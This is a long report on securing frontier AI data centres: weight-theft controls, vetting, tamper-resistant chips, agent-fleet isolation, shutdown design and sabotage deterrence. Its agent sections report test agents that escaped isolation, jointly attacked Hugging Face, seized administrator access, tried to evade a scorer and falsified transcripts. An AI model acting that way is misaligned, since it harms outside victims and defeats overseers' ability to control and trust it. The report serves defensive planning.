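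The experts RAND interviewed had a "heated debate" about bandwidth limits. Some thought the limits were extremely useful and would hardly affect legitimate work, while others thought they would be ineffective and very disruptive. Both groups could be right about different sites. A laboratory that sends out short answers from a huge model can set a low limit, but a public service that produces video for millions of people cannot. Thiergart and colleagues accept this and say a site needs other controls if its model is not much larger than the output it has to send.

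### Who may enter, and with whom

The draft sorts staff into five sensitivity levels. People at the lowest level get basic checks and sign an ordinary confidentiality agreement. From the third level up, staff must also report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs. At the fourth, they must also report travel, and the company interviews them and people who know them. The fifth is for the custodians of the weights, who accept the closest monitoring and restrictions on what they do after leaving the company. The company repeats its checks every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest.

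Only custodians may enter a Red Zone without an escort, and two authorised people must always be present. The company chooses which sensitive commands need approval from two people. For any operation on the weights, at least one of the two must be a custodian. The company can enforce two-person approval by splitting a cryptographic key so that neither person can unlock the weights alone.

This rule works best when few people have access. Suppose a foreign intelligence service approaches everyone with access, and each person independently has a 1 in 200 chance of agreeing to help.

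| People with access | Chance of at least one recruit | Chance of at least two |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 99% | 96% |
| 300 | 78% | 44% |
| 30 | 14% | 1% |

If 30 people have access to the weights, requiring a thief to recruit two accomplices instead of one cuts the risk from 14% to 1%. The requirement makes little difference when 1,000 people have access, though the two recruits would still have to coordinate. Some of RAND's experts insisted that a company could not secure its weights unless it cut access to the low tens of people. Others thought such a cut unnecessary or unworkable.

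A very large site may need more custodians than that for repairs alone. At the failure rate Meta reported for its GPUs, a site with 1.3 million accelerators would have about 620 failures a day. If a restart fixed 73% of them, as in Alibaba's data, about 170 would still need attention. If each took two people an hour, repairs would fill 42 eight-hour shifts every day. The owner could manage with fewer custodians by leaving some broken machines in place or restricting the weights to part of the site. Having a custodian escort an ordinary technician would still take up the custodian's time.

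It is unclear whether a private company can vet people well enough. Its disclosure form is modeled on the one for American security clearances, but the company may use only sources legally open to private employers. Privacy laws in states such as California and Illinois may also restrict how it monitors staff. Thiergart and colleagues think companies may need the government's help, perhaps under new laws. But Thiergart also considers government clearances too slow for the industry, which depends on many engineers who are not American citizens.

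### Chips that resist tampering

Encryption can protect weights on a disk or a cable, but an accelerator has to decrypt them before it can calculate with them. Someone with access to the machine might then try to read them from its memory. Confidential computing reduces this risk by running the calculation in a part of the hardware that the rest of the computer cannot read. In a step called attestation, this hardware must send a signed report that proves which software it is running before it receives the key to the weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic have described how a cloud service could run a model this way. The security company Irregular calls the technology promising for protecting the weights of models with dangerous abilities.

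The SL5 draft calls for stronger protection than current chips offer. An accelerator should control access to its own memory, even if an intruder has taken over its host computer. It should encrypt its traffic with other accelerators, refuse unsigned code, and detect physical tampering, erasing its sensitive data if necessary. Thiergart and colleagues report that Nvidia's Blackwell accelerators still depend on the host computer's main processor for part of this protection, and that makers of commercial chips do not promise that their chips will withstand physical attack.

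An intruder can still use signed code to leak the weights by running individually harmless operations in a certain order. Chips could prevent this by accepting only approved sequences. Ascend-CC (2024), a research design, enforces this without trusting the main processor. A company could instead combine the operations into larger blocks and verify that no combination of blocks leaks anything. This avoids waiting for a chip maker but makes the software harder to write.

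Inspecting deliveries would not reliably catch hardware that was altered before it arrived. The draft requires companies to test a sample of accelerators. If one in 1,000 had been altered, a sample of 100 would include an altered one only 9.5% of the time, and a sample of 3,000 about 95% of the time. Even then, the inspectors would have to recognise the alteration. A change to the design would affect every chip, so inspectors would have no clean chip from the same batch for comparison. Chip makers therefore also have to protect their design and production. They have to add the missing features before they finalise a design, so a company that wants them in 2029 has to start asking years earlier.

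### RAND's data centre for finished models

A data centre that only runs a finished model to answer requests, which is called inference, is easier to seal than one where people develop new models. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) describes an SL5 building for inference. The system has strictly separated parts, with one-way links called data diodes. A diode can be an optical fibre with only a transmitter at one end and only a receiver at the other, so data cannot travel back. Engineers would use mathematical proofs to verify the rules for passing messages between the parts, and would leave out every feature the site does not need.

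| | SL5 draft standard | RAND's inference data centre |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Main use | Developing and running models inside a laboratory | Running a finished model |
| Software | New code after testing and signing | Fixed |
| Main control on data leaving | Limit on outgoing bandwidth | Strict separation and one-way links |
| Readiness | Some chip features missing, personnel questions open | RAND considers it feasible with proven technology |

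The simpler purpose explains much of the difference in readiness. A finished model has to be brought into the building only once, and nobody has a legitimate reason to take it out. The site has no researchers who need to change the code and does not have to exchange training results with other sites. RAND's claim is still an engineering judgement about a design, and RAND recommends detailed plans and prototypes next.

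A cluster that uses one-way links, or data diodes, still needs a bandwidth limit, because diodes control the direction of traffic but not the amount. Requests can enter through one diode and answers can leave through another, but the second diode could carry stolen weights as easily as answers.

RAND acknowledges that limited connections, fixed software and restricted physical access make the design unsuitable for general use. It recommends such sites for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. Fixed software gives an intruder fewer chances to add malicious code, but it also makes flaws discovered after the site opens harder to repair. The model will also become outdated, and replacing it means opening the system to a large transfer of data from outside. The building also can't protect a model that a thief copied during training.

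### What SL5 would cost

Sella Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* estimates that building full-scale SL5 facilities would take tens of billions of dollars. Nevo, the lead author of RAND's 2024 report, proposes that the government own the facilities and run them with private partners, as it does its national laboratories. The estimate is hard to interpret because it does not separate the cost of security from the cost of the site. New Carlisle has already cost $39.3 billion without being an SL5 facility, so a total in the tens of billions could mean that security adds a little or that it doubles the price. Nevo would first build small pilot sites for inference, which could also house a model whose developer discovers only after training that it is dangerous.

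The greater loss may be research time. The people RAND interviewed disagreed most about measures that would harm productivity, collaboration and company culture. Thiergart thinks that dividing information as strictly as American intelligence programmes do would be too expensive for AI companies, and that few leading engineers would agree to move to a remote data centre. If approvals and escorts left New Carlisle idle for an extra 2% of the time, they would waste about $150 million of equipment a year, which is bearable for a site of this size. A delay that let a competitor release a better model first could cost much more, and a company is unlikely to accept that risk unless its rivals have to follow the same rules.

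## What does a large fleet of AI agents add to the problem?

Measures against theft are meant to keep the model file in the building. An agent fleet also acts on other systems, often thousands of times a minute and at hours when few people are watching. So the owner can lose the fleet's work, an intruder can take control of the fleet, and the agents can do damage that nobody told them to do.

### Losing the fleet's work

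At the start of 2026, the median researcher at OpenAI used coding agents only modestly. By mid-August, the median researcher was using more than $600 of computing a day at customer prices, and the heaviest tenth were using more than $7,000, OpenAI reported. At such a company, an outage would interrupt most researchers' daily work as well as any training run.

A fleet can also stop when no machine has failed. The American government has shown that it can order powerful models out of service, according to the University of Surrey's *Frontier AI access is a growing national security question for the UK* (2026). Such an order could stop every agent that an organisation runs on another country's model, and spare transformers and backup generators would not help.

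### Taking the fleet over

An intruder in the management plane may be able to instruct every running agent, or change the settings that new ones start with. Limits on outgoing data do little to prevent this, because an instruction is only a few kilobytes.

Someone with little access may also be able to misuse a fleet. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which six agencies from five countries co-wrote, warns of the "confused deputy", an agent with many permissions that acts for a person with few. In its example, an insider asks an update agent to install a security patch on every device and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because its permissions allow it to. The records of such an attack show a trusted agent doing permitted work, which delays detection. On an AI site, a maintenance agent with access to thousands of servers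 would be an obvious target for such a request.

### When agents exceed their authority

In July 2026, about 1,200 agents that OpenAI meant to keep isolated from one another found a way to communicate during a test of hacking ability, and about 700 of them joined an attack on an outside company, Hugging Face, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI detected suspicious activity on 19 July, six days after the intrusion. The next day, it began stopping the tests and informed Hugging Face. It later quarantined the weights of the model mainly responsible and delayed some training runs, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

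OpenAI confirmed the count of agents made by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). The models were running with reduced safeguards because the test was meant to measure their full ability. The incident is therefore weak evidence about how often agents in ordinary products would do this, but better evidence about research clusters, where developers run new models before all the safeguards are in place.

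Thiergart and colleagues call AI models that might sabotage research or copy themselves outside the facility "a distinct form of insider threat". Their SL5 draft sets no specific measures against such models, on the grounds that defences against hostile states largely protect against them too. A limit on outgoing data does protect against both, because it works no matter who is sending. But much of the draft's protection against human insiders consists of vetting, which has no equivalent for software.

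### Why copies fail together

Copies of one model have the same weights, and they often share instructions, tools and passwords. A flaw in any of these can affect the whole fleet at once, which makes common-cause failure more likely than in a workforce of people with different training and habits. If each of 10,000 agents had an independent one-in-10,000 chance of a serious error on a given day, the operator would expect about one error a day. If that chance came from a shared flaw instead, most days would have no errors, but all 10,000 agents might fail on the same day.

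The July agents shared a mistake of this kind. METR found that many of them believed an automated scorer would check how they had obtained their answers. OpenAI's scorer made no such check, so the agents spent days trying to evade something that did not exist. They had also got stuck on the same kind of task. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with each other.

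However, copies do not always act alike. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and only a small fraction joined the attack. The 700 attackers also influenced one another, so their decisions were not independent. An operator that tests agents one at a time could miss this influence.

Shared equipment is another common cause. In July 2025 a faulty code change reached a group of OpenAI's management machines that mainly handled low-priority work. The group also managed some of the machines that answered customers, so ChatGPT's search function produced many more errors for about 35 minutes, according to OpenAI's *High error rates in gpt-4.1-mini API and ChatGPT Search*. Separating important work from low-priority work protects the important work only if the two don't depend on the same management system.

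Making agents different helps only if the differences are deliberate. *Caging the Agents* (Maiti, 2026) describes a healthcare company's fleet of nine agents that had accidentally ended up with different software versions and uneven security settings, so a fix that reached one agent could miss another. An operator should therefore patch all its agents in the same way, but use a different model, or ordinary software, for the systems that monitor them.

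### Separate networks for agents, management and cooling

A site needs separate networks for the agents, the management plane and the building controls. In August, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) advised operators to separate the machines where agents act from supporting systems and from the machines that run the model, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*.

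After the July incident, OpenAI concluded that denying agents direct internet access is not enough if they can reach an internal service with its own outside connections. A designer should therefore treat everything the agents can reach, including shared services, and everything those services can reach, as part of the agents' network.

Building controls need the strictest separation from agents because they can do physical damage quickly. Cooling water can overheat within two minutes of a pump stopping, so an agent that could switch off pumps might cause an outage before anyone intervened. Agents can still watch for early signs of a failing pump through a one-way link that sends them temperature readings but can't carry commands back.

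Some operators will want agents to adjust the cooling as well, since small improvements save a lot of electricity at this scale. The agents could propose settings to a simple controller that they cannot reprogram and that rejects anything outside a fixed range. The Australian Cyber Security Centre warns that an agent told to maximise uptime might disable security updates to avoid restarts. Similarly, an agent told to save electricity might use up the reserve of cold water that a hall needs in a power cut. The centre also advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, and few operators would describe cooling a gigawatt site that way.

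### Outbound connections and credentials

The NCSC recommends blocking all network connections by default and permitting only those a task requires. According to Turner's *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*, the NCSC grades network restrictions on four levels, from agents that can connect to anything to agents that have no outside connection and use a locally hosted model. Most businesses would find the highest level hard to reach because they rent their models over the internet. An AI developer already has its model on site, so it could run many research agents this way.

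Agents that do need outside connections can have a short list of permitted destinations. In Maiti's design, research agents may contact the model provider, a code-hosting service and a project tracker. The network blocks and records anything else, so a blocked attempt also serves as an alarm. Staff have to update the lists as internet addresses change and researchers ask for exceptions. Maiti was a security executive at the company, and the design covered nine agents rather than 30,000, so its success there does not show how much work it would take on a large cluster. OpenAI has since added two independent layers of network isolation for its riskier research work, one around each agent's environment and one around the cluster. It is also adding controls to stop agents from changing these boundaries.

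A credential, such as a password or access key, lets an agent use another system. Maiti found 12 keys in one agent's settings file, where anyone who took over the agent could have copied them. He moved the keys to a separate program that adds them to the agent's approved requests, so the agent never sees them. The NCSC recommends that each agent have its own identity and credentials that expire as soon as practical. A thief who copies a key at a random moment can use it for half its lifetime on average, which is 30 minutes for a key that lasts an hour and six months for one that lasts a year.

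Short-lived keys also help in an emergency. If the issuing system stops renewing them, every agent loses access within an hour, including any that didn't receive the order to stop. This works only if other systems check the key at each request. The Australian Cyber Security Centre warns that a system that checks permission only at startup may keep accepting an agent after someone withdraws its access.

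### Partitions and fleet-wide changes

The operator can divide a fleet into partitions of limited size, each with its own network, storage and credentials. An intruder who takes over one partition, or a bad instruction that spreads among its agents, then affects hundreds of agents rather than the whole fleet. In IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated*, Brian Trzupek, an executive at the security company DigiCert, similarly suggests that ordinary businesses list all their agents and divide them into small groups whose access they can revoke. Partitions make it harder for agents to share work, so a project that needs 5,000 agents to cooperate will need an exception to the size limit or a carefully monitored link between partitions.

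A change to the whole fleet's instructions, software or permissions affects every partition, so a company should require two people to approve it. Both approvers should be human, because a request that deceived one copy of a model would probably deceive another copy. The operator can also apply the change to one partition first and check for problems before extending it to the others.

### Who may order a shutdown

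On 27 June, two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity by agents in the same test. The staff on call investigated and advised that stopping the test was unnecessary. OpenAI has since adopted a rule that staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Under that rule, the staff on call might have decided differently. OpenAI is also working on a system that would end a test automatically if nobody responds to an alarm.

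Requiring two people to approve a shutdown would slow it down. The American security catalogue that the SL5 draft builds on tells organisations to consider this risk where safety depends on an immediate response. An operator could let any one person on duty stop a partition but require two people to restart it. A malicious employee acting alone could then cause a small outage but could not restart a stopped fleet.

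Authority is less clear when several organisations share a site. At New Carlisle, Amazon could cut the power, but Anthropic understands what the agents are doing. Their contract should specify what each may do and whom to call. Governments may also want the authority to shut systems down. A stalled bill in Congress would let the Department of Homeland Security shut down frontier systems, and California has asked a panel of experts to study the idea, according to The Indian Express' *What is a kill switch, and why is it hard to build* (2026).

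### What happens while the fleet is stopping

Suppose a fleet has 10,000 agents and each takes six actions a minute. If a shutdown takes five minutes and every agent works until the end, the fleet takes

10,000 × 6 × 5 = 300,000 actions

after somebody gives the order. If the agents stop at a steady rate over the five minutes, it takes half as many.

In November 2026 OpenAI announced a faster system called Control Room, which it says can stop a job within 35 seconds. According to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Develops AI Kill Switch For Rogue Models* (2026), the machine running a model checks that the job still has permission before the model produces any output, and staff stop the job by withdrawing that permission. The delay occurs because the machines store recent permissions briefly instead of asking again for each request. The fleet in the example would take 35,000 actions in 35 seconds, and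 1.8 million in the 30 minutes that staff may spend deciding whether an alarm is false. Once a shutdown takes only seconds, an operator can therefore prevent many more actions by deciding sooner than by speeding up the shutdown further.

### If the intruder controls the management plane

An intruder who controls the management plane could block a stop command sent through it, or restart the agents afterwards. The agents themselves might be the intruders. By 19 July, OpenAI's agents had gained full administrator access to one of the company's research clusters.

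Model output stops if Control Room fails, so an attacker who disabled the service would halt the fleet rather than free it. This also means that a fault in one service can halt all the research that depends on it. The design doesn't protect against an intruder who makes the service grant false permissions. Richard Ho, OpenAI's head of hardware, argued in 2025 that shutdown "has to be built into the hardware" because software safeguards depend on the security of the machines beneath them, according to TechRadar's *'The models are really devious'*.

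An operator can build a second way to stop the fleet, with its own cables and passwords, controlled from a guarded room. It should be able to switch things off but not on, so that an intruder who reached it could cause only an outage. Staff would first use it to cut the site's outside connections, which stops new actions beyond the building and preserves the machines' memory for investigators. If that isn't enough, they can cut power to the racks. The cooling, storage and security systems need separate circuits so that they keep running.

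### What a shutdown leaves behind

A sudden stop interrupts agents mid-task. One may have deleted an old file but not yet written its replacement, and another may leave a connection open. In Control Room, the researcher's own program keeps running after the model's output stops, so responders also have to check what that program is doing. If one in 1,000 of the 300,000 actions in the example changed something outside the cluster, staff would have 300 changes to examine, which would take 50 hours at ten minutes each.

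OpenAI's responders had to remove 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. On 19 July, agents running a different model had regained administrator access with material that earlier agents had left in a shared system. Before restarting a fleet, staff therefore need to clean the systems it used, replace its credentials and make sure the agents do not reload the instructions that caused the trouble.

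Reliable records make this much easier. METR found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts it examined, though only on a small scale. The operator should keep network and storage logs where no agent can alter them and compare them with the agents' own transcripts.

An operator also needs a complete list of what is running. OpenAI's staff reported on 23 July that they had shut down all work on the family of models behind the attack, but on 29 July they found another checkpoint from the same family still in use. Homeland Security Newswire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* recommends a "stand-down drill", in which an organisation orders agents working as a team to stop, then checks that they have lost access and are doing nothing. The organisation should run the drill before giving agents access to important systems, and it would be sensible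 to repeat it after every major change to the fleet.

### What a false alarm costs

Frequent false alarms would make staff reluctant to stop the fleet. Suppose a monitoring system wrongly flags one action in a million, and each alarm stops the affected partition for 30 minutes. The table uses the same 10,000 agents, divided into partitions of different sizes.

| Agents per partition | Actions by one partition in a five-minute shutdown | Working time between its false alarms | Share of time stopped |
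| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 | 300,000 | 17 minutes | 64% |
| 1,000 | 30,000 | 2.8 hours | 15% |
| 100 | 3,000 | 28 hours | 1.8% |
| 10 | 300 | 12 days | 0.2% |

With a single partition, this apparently accurate monitor would keep the fleet idle most of the time. With 100 agents in each partition, so little work is lost that staff can stop a partition first and investigate afterwards. They would still face about 85 false alarms a day across the fleet, enough to occupy two people around the clock. Partitions help less if a shared flaw affects all of them at once, so the operator also needs a way to stop the whole fleet.

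Monitoring also uses computing power. OpenAI estimates that its own monitoring uses about 20% as much as the work it monitors. Stopping a whole site is more expensive. An idle hour at New Carlisle would waste about $900,000 worth of equipment time, and businesses that relied on the agents for their daily work would lose more. Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio warns in ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* that a shutdown triggered too readily could do economic harm. If agents also watch the cluster's training runs, people must take over that work when the agents are stopped, so the site needs enough trained staff to run without its fleet.

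### What switching off a site cannot do

Cutting the power to a building stops the agents running there but does not undo what they have already done. If an agent has sent a payment instruction to a bank, stopping the agent may not cancel the payment, as Gulf News' *AI's kill switch* points out. Cutting the power also does not stop copies of the model running elsewhere. A company that runs its model in three states has to stop it in all three, and it has no way to shut down a stolen copy or one it has released to the public.

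People outside the company may be the first to notice the damage, and they may have to repair it. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. The next day OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI's alert came on 19 July. The NCSC advises operators to label their agents' outgoing traffic so that outsiders can identify its source. A victim could then tell the operator which agents to stop, unless the agents had found a way out that avoids the labels.

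## Is it safer to concentrate compute or to spread it out?

Spreading a company's chips over several sites makes it much less likely that one disaster destroys them all, but more likely that the company loses some of them. It also gives thieves more places to steal from.

### One site or four

Suppose a company owns $40 billion of computing equipment, and each of its sites has a 10% chance of being totally destroyed each year, whatever its size. The true figure is surely far lower for most sites, but 10% makes the arithmetic easy to follow. The results below assume that the sites fail independently.

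| Equal sites | Expected loss per year | Chance of losing everything | Chance of losing at least one site |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | $4 billion | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | $4 billion | 1% | 19% |
| 4 | $4 billion | 0.01% | 34% |
| 8 | $4 billion | 0.000001% | 57% |

For four sites, the chance of losing everything is 0.1⁴ = 0.0001, and the chance of losing at least one is 1 − 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.34. The expected loss is the same in every row, so it doesn't favor either option. Spreading out is better if losing everything would be more than four times as bad as losing a quarter, for example because it would bankrupt the company. Most of the benefit comes from the second site, which cuts the chance of total loss by nine percentage points, while the next two together cut it by less than one.

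The 10% figure may change with the size of the site. Stein argues that dispersal makes each site less valuable to an attacker, which should lower the figure. But four small sites may have weaker guards and fewer spares than one large one, which would raise it. At 12% per site, the expected loss would be $4.8 billion a year, so the company would be accepting an extra $800 million a year in expected losses to avoid the worst case.

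Theft works differently, because one stolen copy of the weights is as bad as four. If all four sites hold a copy and each has a 10% chance of theft, the chance that at least one copy is stolen is also 34%. To match the 10% risk of a single site, the company would have to reduce the chance at each of the four to 2.6% while dividing its security staff among them.

### When the sites fail together

Distance between sites helps protect them from being damaged by the same fire or flood, but less reliably from being attacked by the same enemy. Drones hit three Yandex sites within days of one another. Stein recalls that in 2025 Ukraine smuggled more than 100 small drones into Russia in cargo trucks and used them against air bases thousands of miles from the border.

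Suppose each site's annual risk is still 10%, but half of it comes from a coordinated campaign that has a 5% chance of happening each year and would destroy all four sites. In years without a campaign, each site has a 5.3% chance of an independent disaster, which keeps its total risk at 10%.

| Source of each site's 10% risk | Chance of losing at least one | Chance of losing all four |
| --- | --- | --- |
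| Independent disasters only | 34% | 0.01% |
| Half disasters, half campaign | 23% | 5% |
| Campaign only | 10% | 10% |

The campaign raises the chance of total loss from one in 10,000 to one in 20. That is still half the 10% chance with a single site, but without the campaign, four sites would almost remove the risk. Adding another four would hardly help, because nearly all the remaining risk comes from the campaign. The company would do better to look for whatever lets one enemy reach all its sites, such as a common management plane, a single supplier of cooling controls, or locations within range of the same missiles.

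If the attacker is a thief instead of a campaign, the middle column also gives the chance that a copy of the weights is stolen. When one administrator password opens all four sites, its theft is a single event, so adding sites does not multiply that part of the risk. But even in the last row, four sites are no safer against theft than one.

### Why training favours one place

During training, each group of accelerators works on different examples and calculates how every weight in the model should change. The groups then combine their results before the next step. If the model has a trillion weights and each change takes two bytes, a group has to send two terabytes per step, which takes 160 seconds on a link of 100 gigabits per second. If the calculation for a step takes ten seconds (an invented figure), the machines would spend most of their time waiting.

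More fibre solves this problem. Sixteen such links would carry the corrections within ten seconds, and a single modern fibre pair can match their combined capacity. A company that can pay for a gigawatt site can usually pay for fibre between two such sites.

Delay is harder to reduce by spending money. A very large model does not fit on one accelerator, so engineers split each layer's calculation among several, which exchange partial results many times within a step. Light takes about five milliseconds to travel 1,000 km through fibre, a thousand times as long as it takes to cross a 1 km campus. Engineers therefore keep these frequent exchanges inside one building, usually inside one group of racks, and send only the combined corrections between sites.

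### What training across sites can do

Large companies have split training runs across data centres for years. Google trained the largest of its first Gemini models this way in 2023. In November 2025, Microsoft announced that it had linked new sites in Wisconsin and Atlanta, roughly 1,000 km apart, with dedicated fibre so they could work on one training job. Developers have published little about how they divided their training runs in 2026, so these cases are a lower bound on what is possible.

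Other methods reduce the traffic. In DiLoCo, which Google DeepMind published in 2023, each site trains its own copy of the model for about 500 steps before the sites combine their changes. In the example above, a 100-gigabit link would hold up training for 160 seconds after every 5,000 seconds of work, or about 3% of the time. DiLoCo matched ordinary training in experiments, but only on models with at most 400 million weights. In 2024 the company Prime Intellect used a similar method to train a model with 10 billion weights on machines on three continents, connected over the ordinary internet. Meta's largest Llama 3 model, from the same year, took about 600 times as much computation to train.

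A company with its own fibre can probably train a frontier model across a handful of sites, but nobody has publicly trained one on machines scattered across the internet. Hiding a frontier run among thousands of small server rooms remains speculative.

Dividing a training run across four sites makes it more robust only if the run can continue on three. If the software needs all four at every step, losing any one stops the run, and the chance of that is 34%, compared with 10% for a single site. DiLoCo makes it fairly easy to continue on three, because each site already holds a full copy of the model and works alone most of the time.

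### Why single-facility enclaves get in the way

A security team wants to avoid having a full copy of the model at each site. A thief could also use the fast links between sites to steal the model. The sixteen links in the example carry two terabytes in ten seconds, so they could carry out a one-terabyte copy in five seconds.

The SL5 draft does not allow such links between its single-building enclaves. At 10 megabits per second, one of the limits worked out earlier, sending one set of corrections would take 18 days. Thiergart and colleagues speculatively suggest that sites could still train together if couriers carried encrypted disks between them once a day, allowing the sites to combine their changes. If each step took ten seconds, each site would work alone for 8,640 steps, about 17 times as many as in DiLoCo.

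Thiergart and colleagues are referring to reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from the attempts that succeed. It is easier to split across sites than earlier stages of training, because much of the computing goes into producing the attempts, and the machines that produce them don't need constant contact with one another. They do need fresh copies of the model's weights from time to time. If the copies are a day old, the model learns from the attempts of a slightly worse version of itself, which affects some training methods more than others.

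A company at SL5 may have to choose between spreading a training run across sites, so that it can survive the loss of a building, and keeping it in an enclave that can stop a thief from leaving with the weights. For most training, the enclave seems better, because the company can rebuild a site but cannot recover stolen weights.

### Inference spreads more easily

The copies of a model that answer requests don't exchange results with one another. Requests and answers are small, so sites running these copies need only ordinary network connections. Even sealed inference centres like RAND's could therefore be spread across several locations.

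Spreading compute across more sites also makes spare capacity cheaper. If two sites share the work and either must be able to carry all of it alone, the company has to buy twice the capacity it needs. If four sites share the work and any three must be able to carry it, the company has to buy only a third more than it needs, but it also has two more copies of the weights to guard.

A reasonable compromise is to keep the newest and most dangerous model at one or two heavily protected sites and to spread out older models that many people depend on. Theft of an older model usually does less harm than theft of the newest one, but an outage does more. The compromise fails for a dangerous model that many people need at all hours, because each additional site protects against outages but also adds a place where the model could be stolen.

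### Deterrence by sabotage

A cluster's location and protection may affect how states respond to it. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that rivals can deter one another from the most dangerous AI projects as long as those projects remain vulnerable to attack.

*Superintelligence Strategy* defines superintelligence as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. It argues that a state that alone controlled such a system might invent weapons no rival could resist, and that if the state lost control of the system, everyone would be in danger. Rivals would therefore have a reason to stop the project either way. They would also have the means, because a frontier cluster is enormous, gives off a lot of heat and depends on fragile supply chains. A government that knows this should expect sabotage if it bids for dominance, and so should hold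 back.

Hendrycks and colleagues call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. But nuclear deterrence threatens punishment after an attack, while MAIM threatens to disable a project before it succeeds. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, add that the threat can therefore work even if nobody can tell who carried out the sabotage.

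The possible measures escalate from spying to covert interference with training runs, then to open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, physical strikes. Hendrycks and colleagues deny that they are calling for attacks. In their view, states will be tempted to sabotage a threatening project anyway, and agreed steps would make such sabotage less likely to get out of control.

They propose that governments have large clusters built far from cities, so that a strike would kill few civilians, and avoid hardening them so thoroughly that rivals lose hope of stopping a project. Burying a gigawatt of servers would be slow and expensive, and a rival who saw the digging would have a reason to strike before it was finished. Fire walls, spare transformers and model checkpoints stored far away are much less provocative, because they shorten an outage without making a project impossible to stop.

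Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) point out in *Against racing to AGI* that if projects became very resistant to cyberattack and covert sabotage, only the threat of missiles would remain, which they consider dangerously unstable. A site that met SL5 would remove many of a rival's options short of a missile strike. That is still a weak reason to leave weights exposed, because the weaknesses that let a rival government quietly spoil a training run would often let it, or a criminal group, steal the model.

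### Can rivals see what they would have to stop?

A state has to know when a rival's project has become dangerous. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) describes two ways to get this wrong. American analysts might mistake China's stockpiling of chips for a national cloud service for a rush to superintelligence, which could lead to needless sabotage and retaliation. Or they might miss a new algorithm that needs few chips. The second error has some precedent, since the Chinese company DeepSeek's R1 model surprised senior American policymakers in January 2025.

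Analysts can use satellite images to measure a site's buildings and estimate its power, but not to tell whether it is training a new model or serving customers, which can change from week to week. A state needs spies or inspectors to find out. AI Frontiers notes that the access needed to monitor a project could also be used to steal from it, so its owner may treat monitoring as an attack.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that there is a recognisable line to watch for, which they call an intelligence recursion, when a large fleet of AIs designs the next generation with no human involvement. They say most projections put superintelligence months to years after that point, which is long enough to respond. Inspections and devices that verify where chips are could improve monitoring later. They also say deterrence doesn't need an exact line. American generals have hinted at a nuclear response to a devastating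 cyberattack without saying how devastating it would have to be, and no rival has tested them.

Hendrycks and Khoja's argument about ambiguity is fair, but the line is less clear than they suggest. Developers are handing research to agents gradually, and no visible event will mark the point when human researchers stop mattering. The estimate of months to years is also a forecast about something that has never happened. They are more convincing when they argue that poor visibility makes any race dangerous, whether or not anyone adopts their doctrine.

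### Would anyone carry out the threat?

Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, doubt that a state would dare to sabotage a rival's AI. The 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China's leaders might therefore prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war, and if American leaders expected this, the threat of sabotage would not deter them. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* also questions whether dominance would be complete, because dozens of nuclear warheads would probably survive even an advanced attempt to disable an arsenal.

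The opposite worry is that somebody would act too soon. In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) warn of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror" in which each side watches the other with near paranoia. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) add that fears of a first strike, even if unfounded, could make states quick to act in a crisis.

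Rehman and colleagues also argue that the threat gives a determined state little reason to stop, since halting its own project would leave it about as badly off as having a rival wreck it. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat is useful even against such a state, because the state would have to spend money and time on protection, which would slow it down, and it might choose less alarming methods. This claim is more modest than the claim that the threat deters, and more believable. But a state that spends heavily on protection also becomes harder to stop by mild means, which is the danger that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe.

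Neither the American nor the Chinese government seems to think in these terms yet. Rendall and colleagues find that China does not appear determined to race to superintelligence. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr judges that American officials assume the United States will stay ahead, while Chinese experts expect a gradual contest.

### Dispersal as the alternative

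Mazarr, one of the three RAND researchers who wrote the 2025 critique, recommends the opposite approach to siting. He argues that neither country could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons, so the threat is not credible. He proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and that the United States hide, disperse, defend and harden its own so that nobody could gain by striking first. He believes that peace during the Cold War rested on each side's confidence that its forces would survive a first strike.

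His RAND colleagues Frelinger and Mueller (2026) take a similar view in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. They want the United States to prioritise making its AI industry more resilient over winning the AI race. Wildeford and Delaney add that an owner could rebuild a destroyed data centre or move its training elsewhere, and that future projects might be distributed or hidden.

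Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a secretive, heavily fortified race would invite panic, because if a state hardened its projects while refusing to negotiate, its rivals would take this as proof of hostile intentions. A reader commenting on Wildeford and Delaney's article suggests that states might agree to keep their compute centralised, even after they no longer need to, so that each could still see and threaten the other's.

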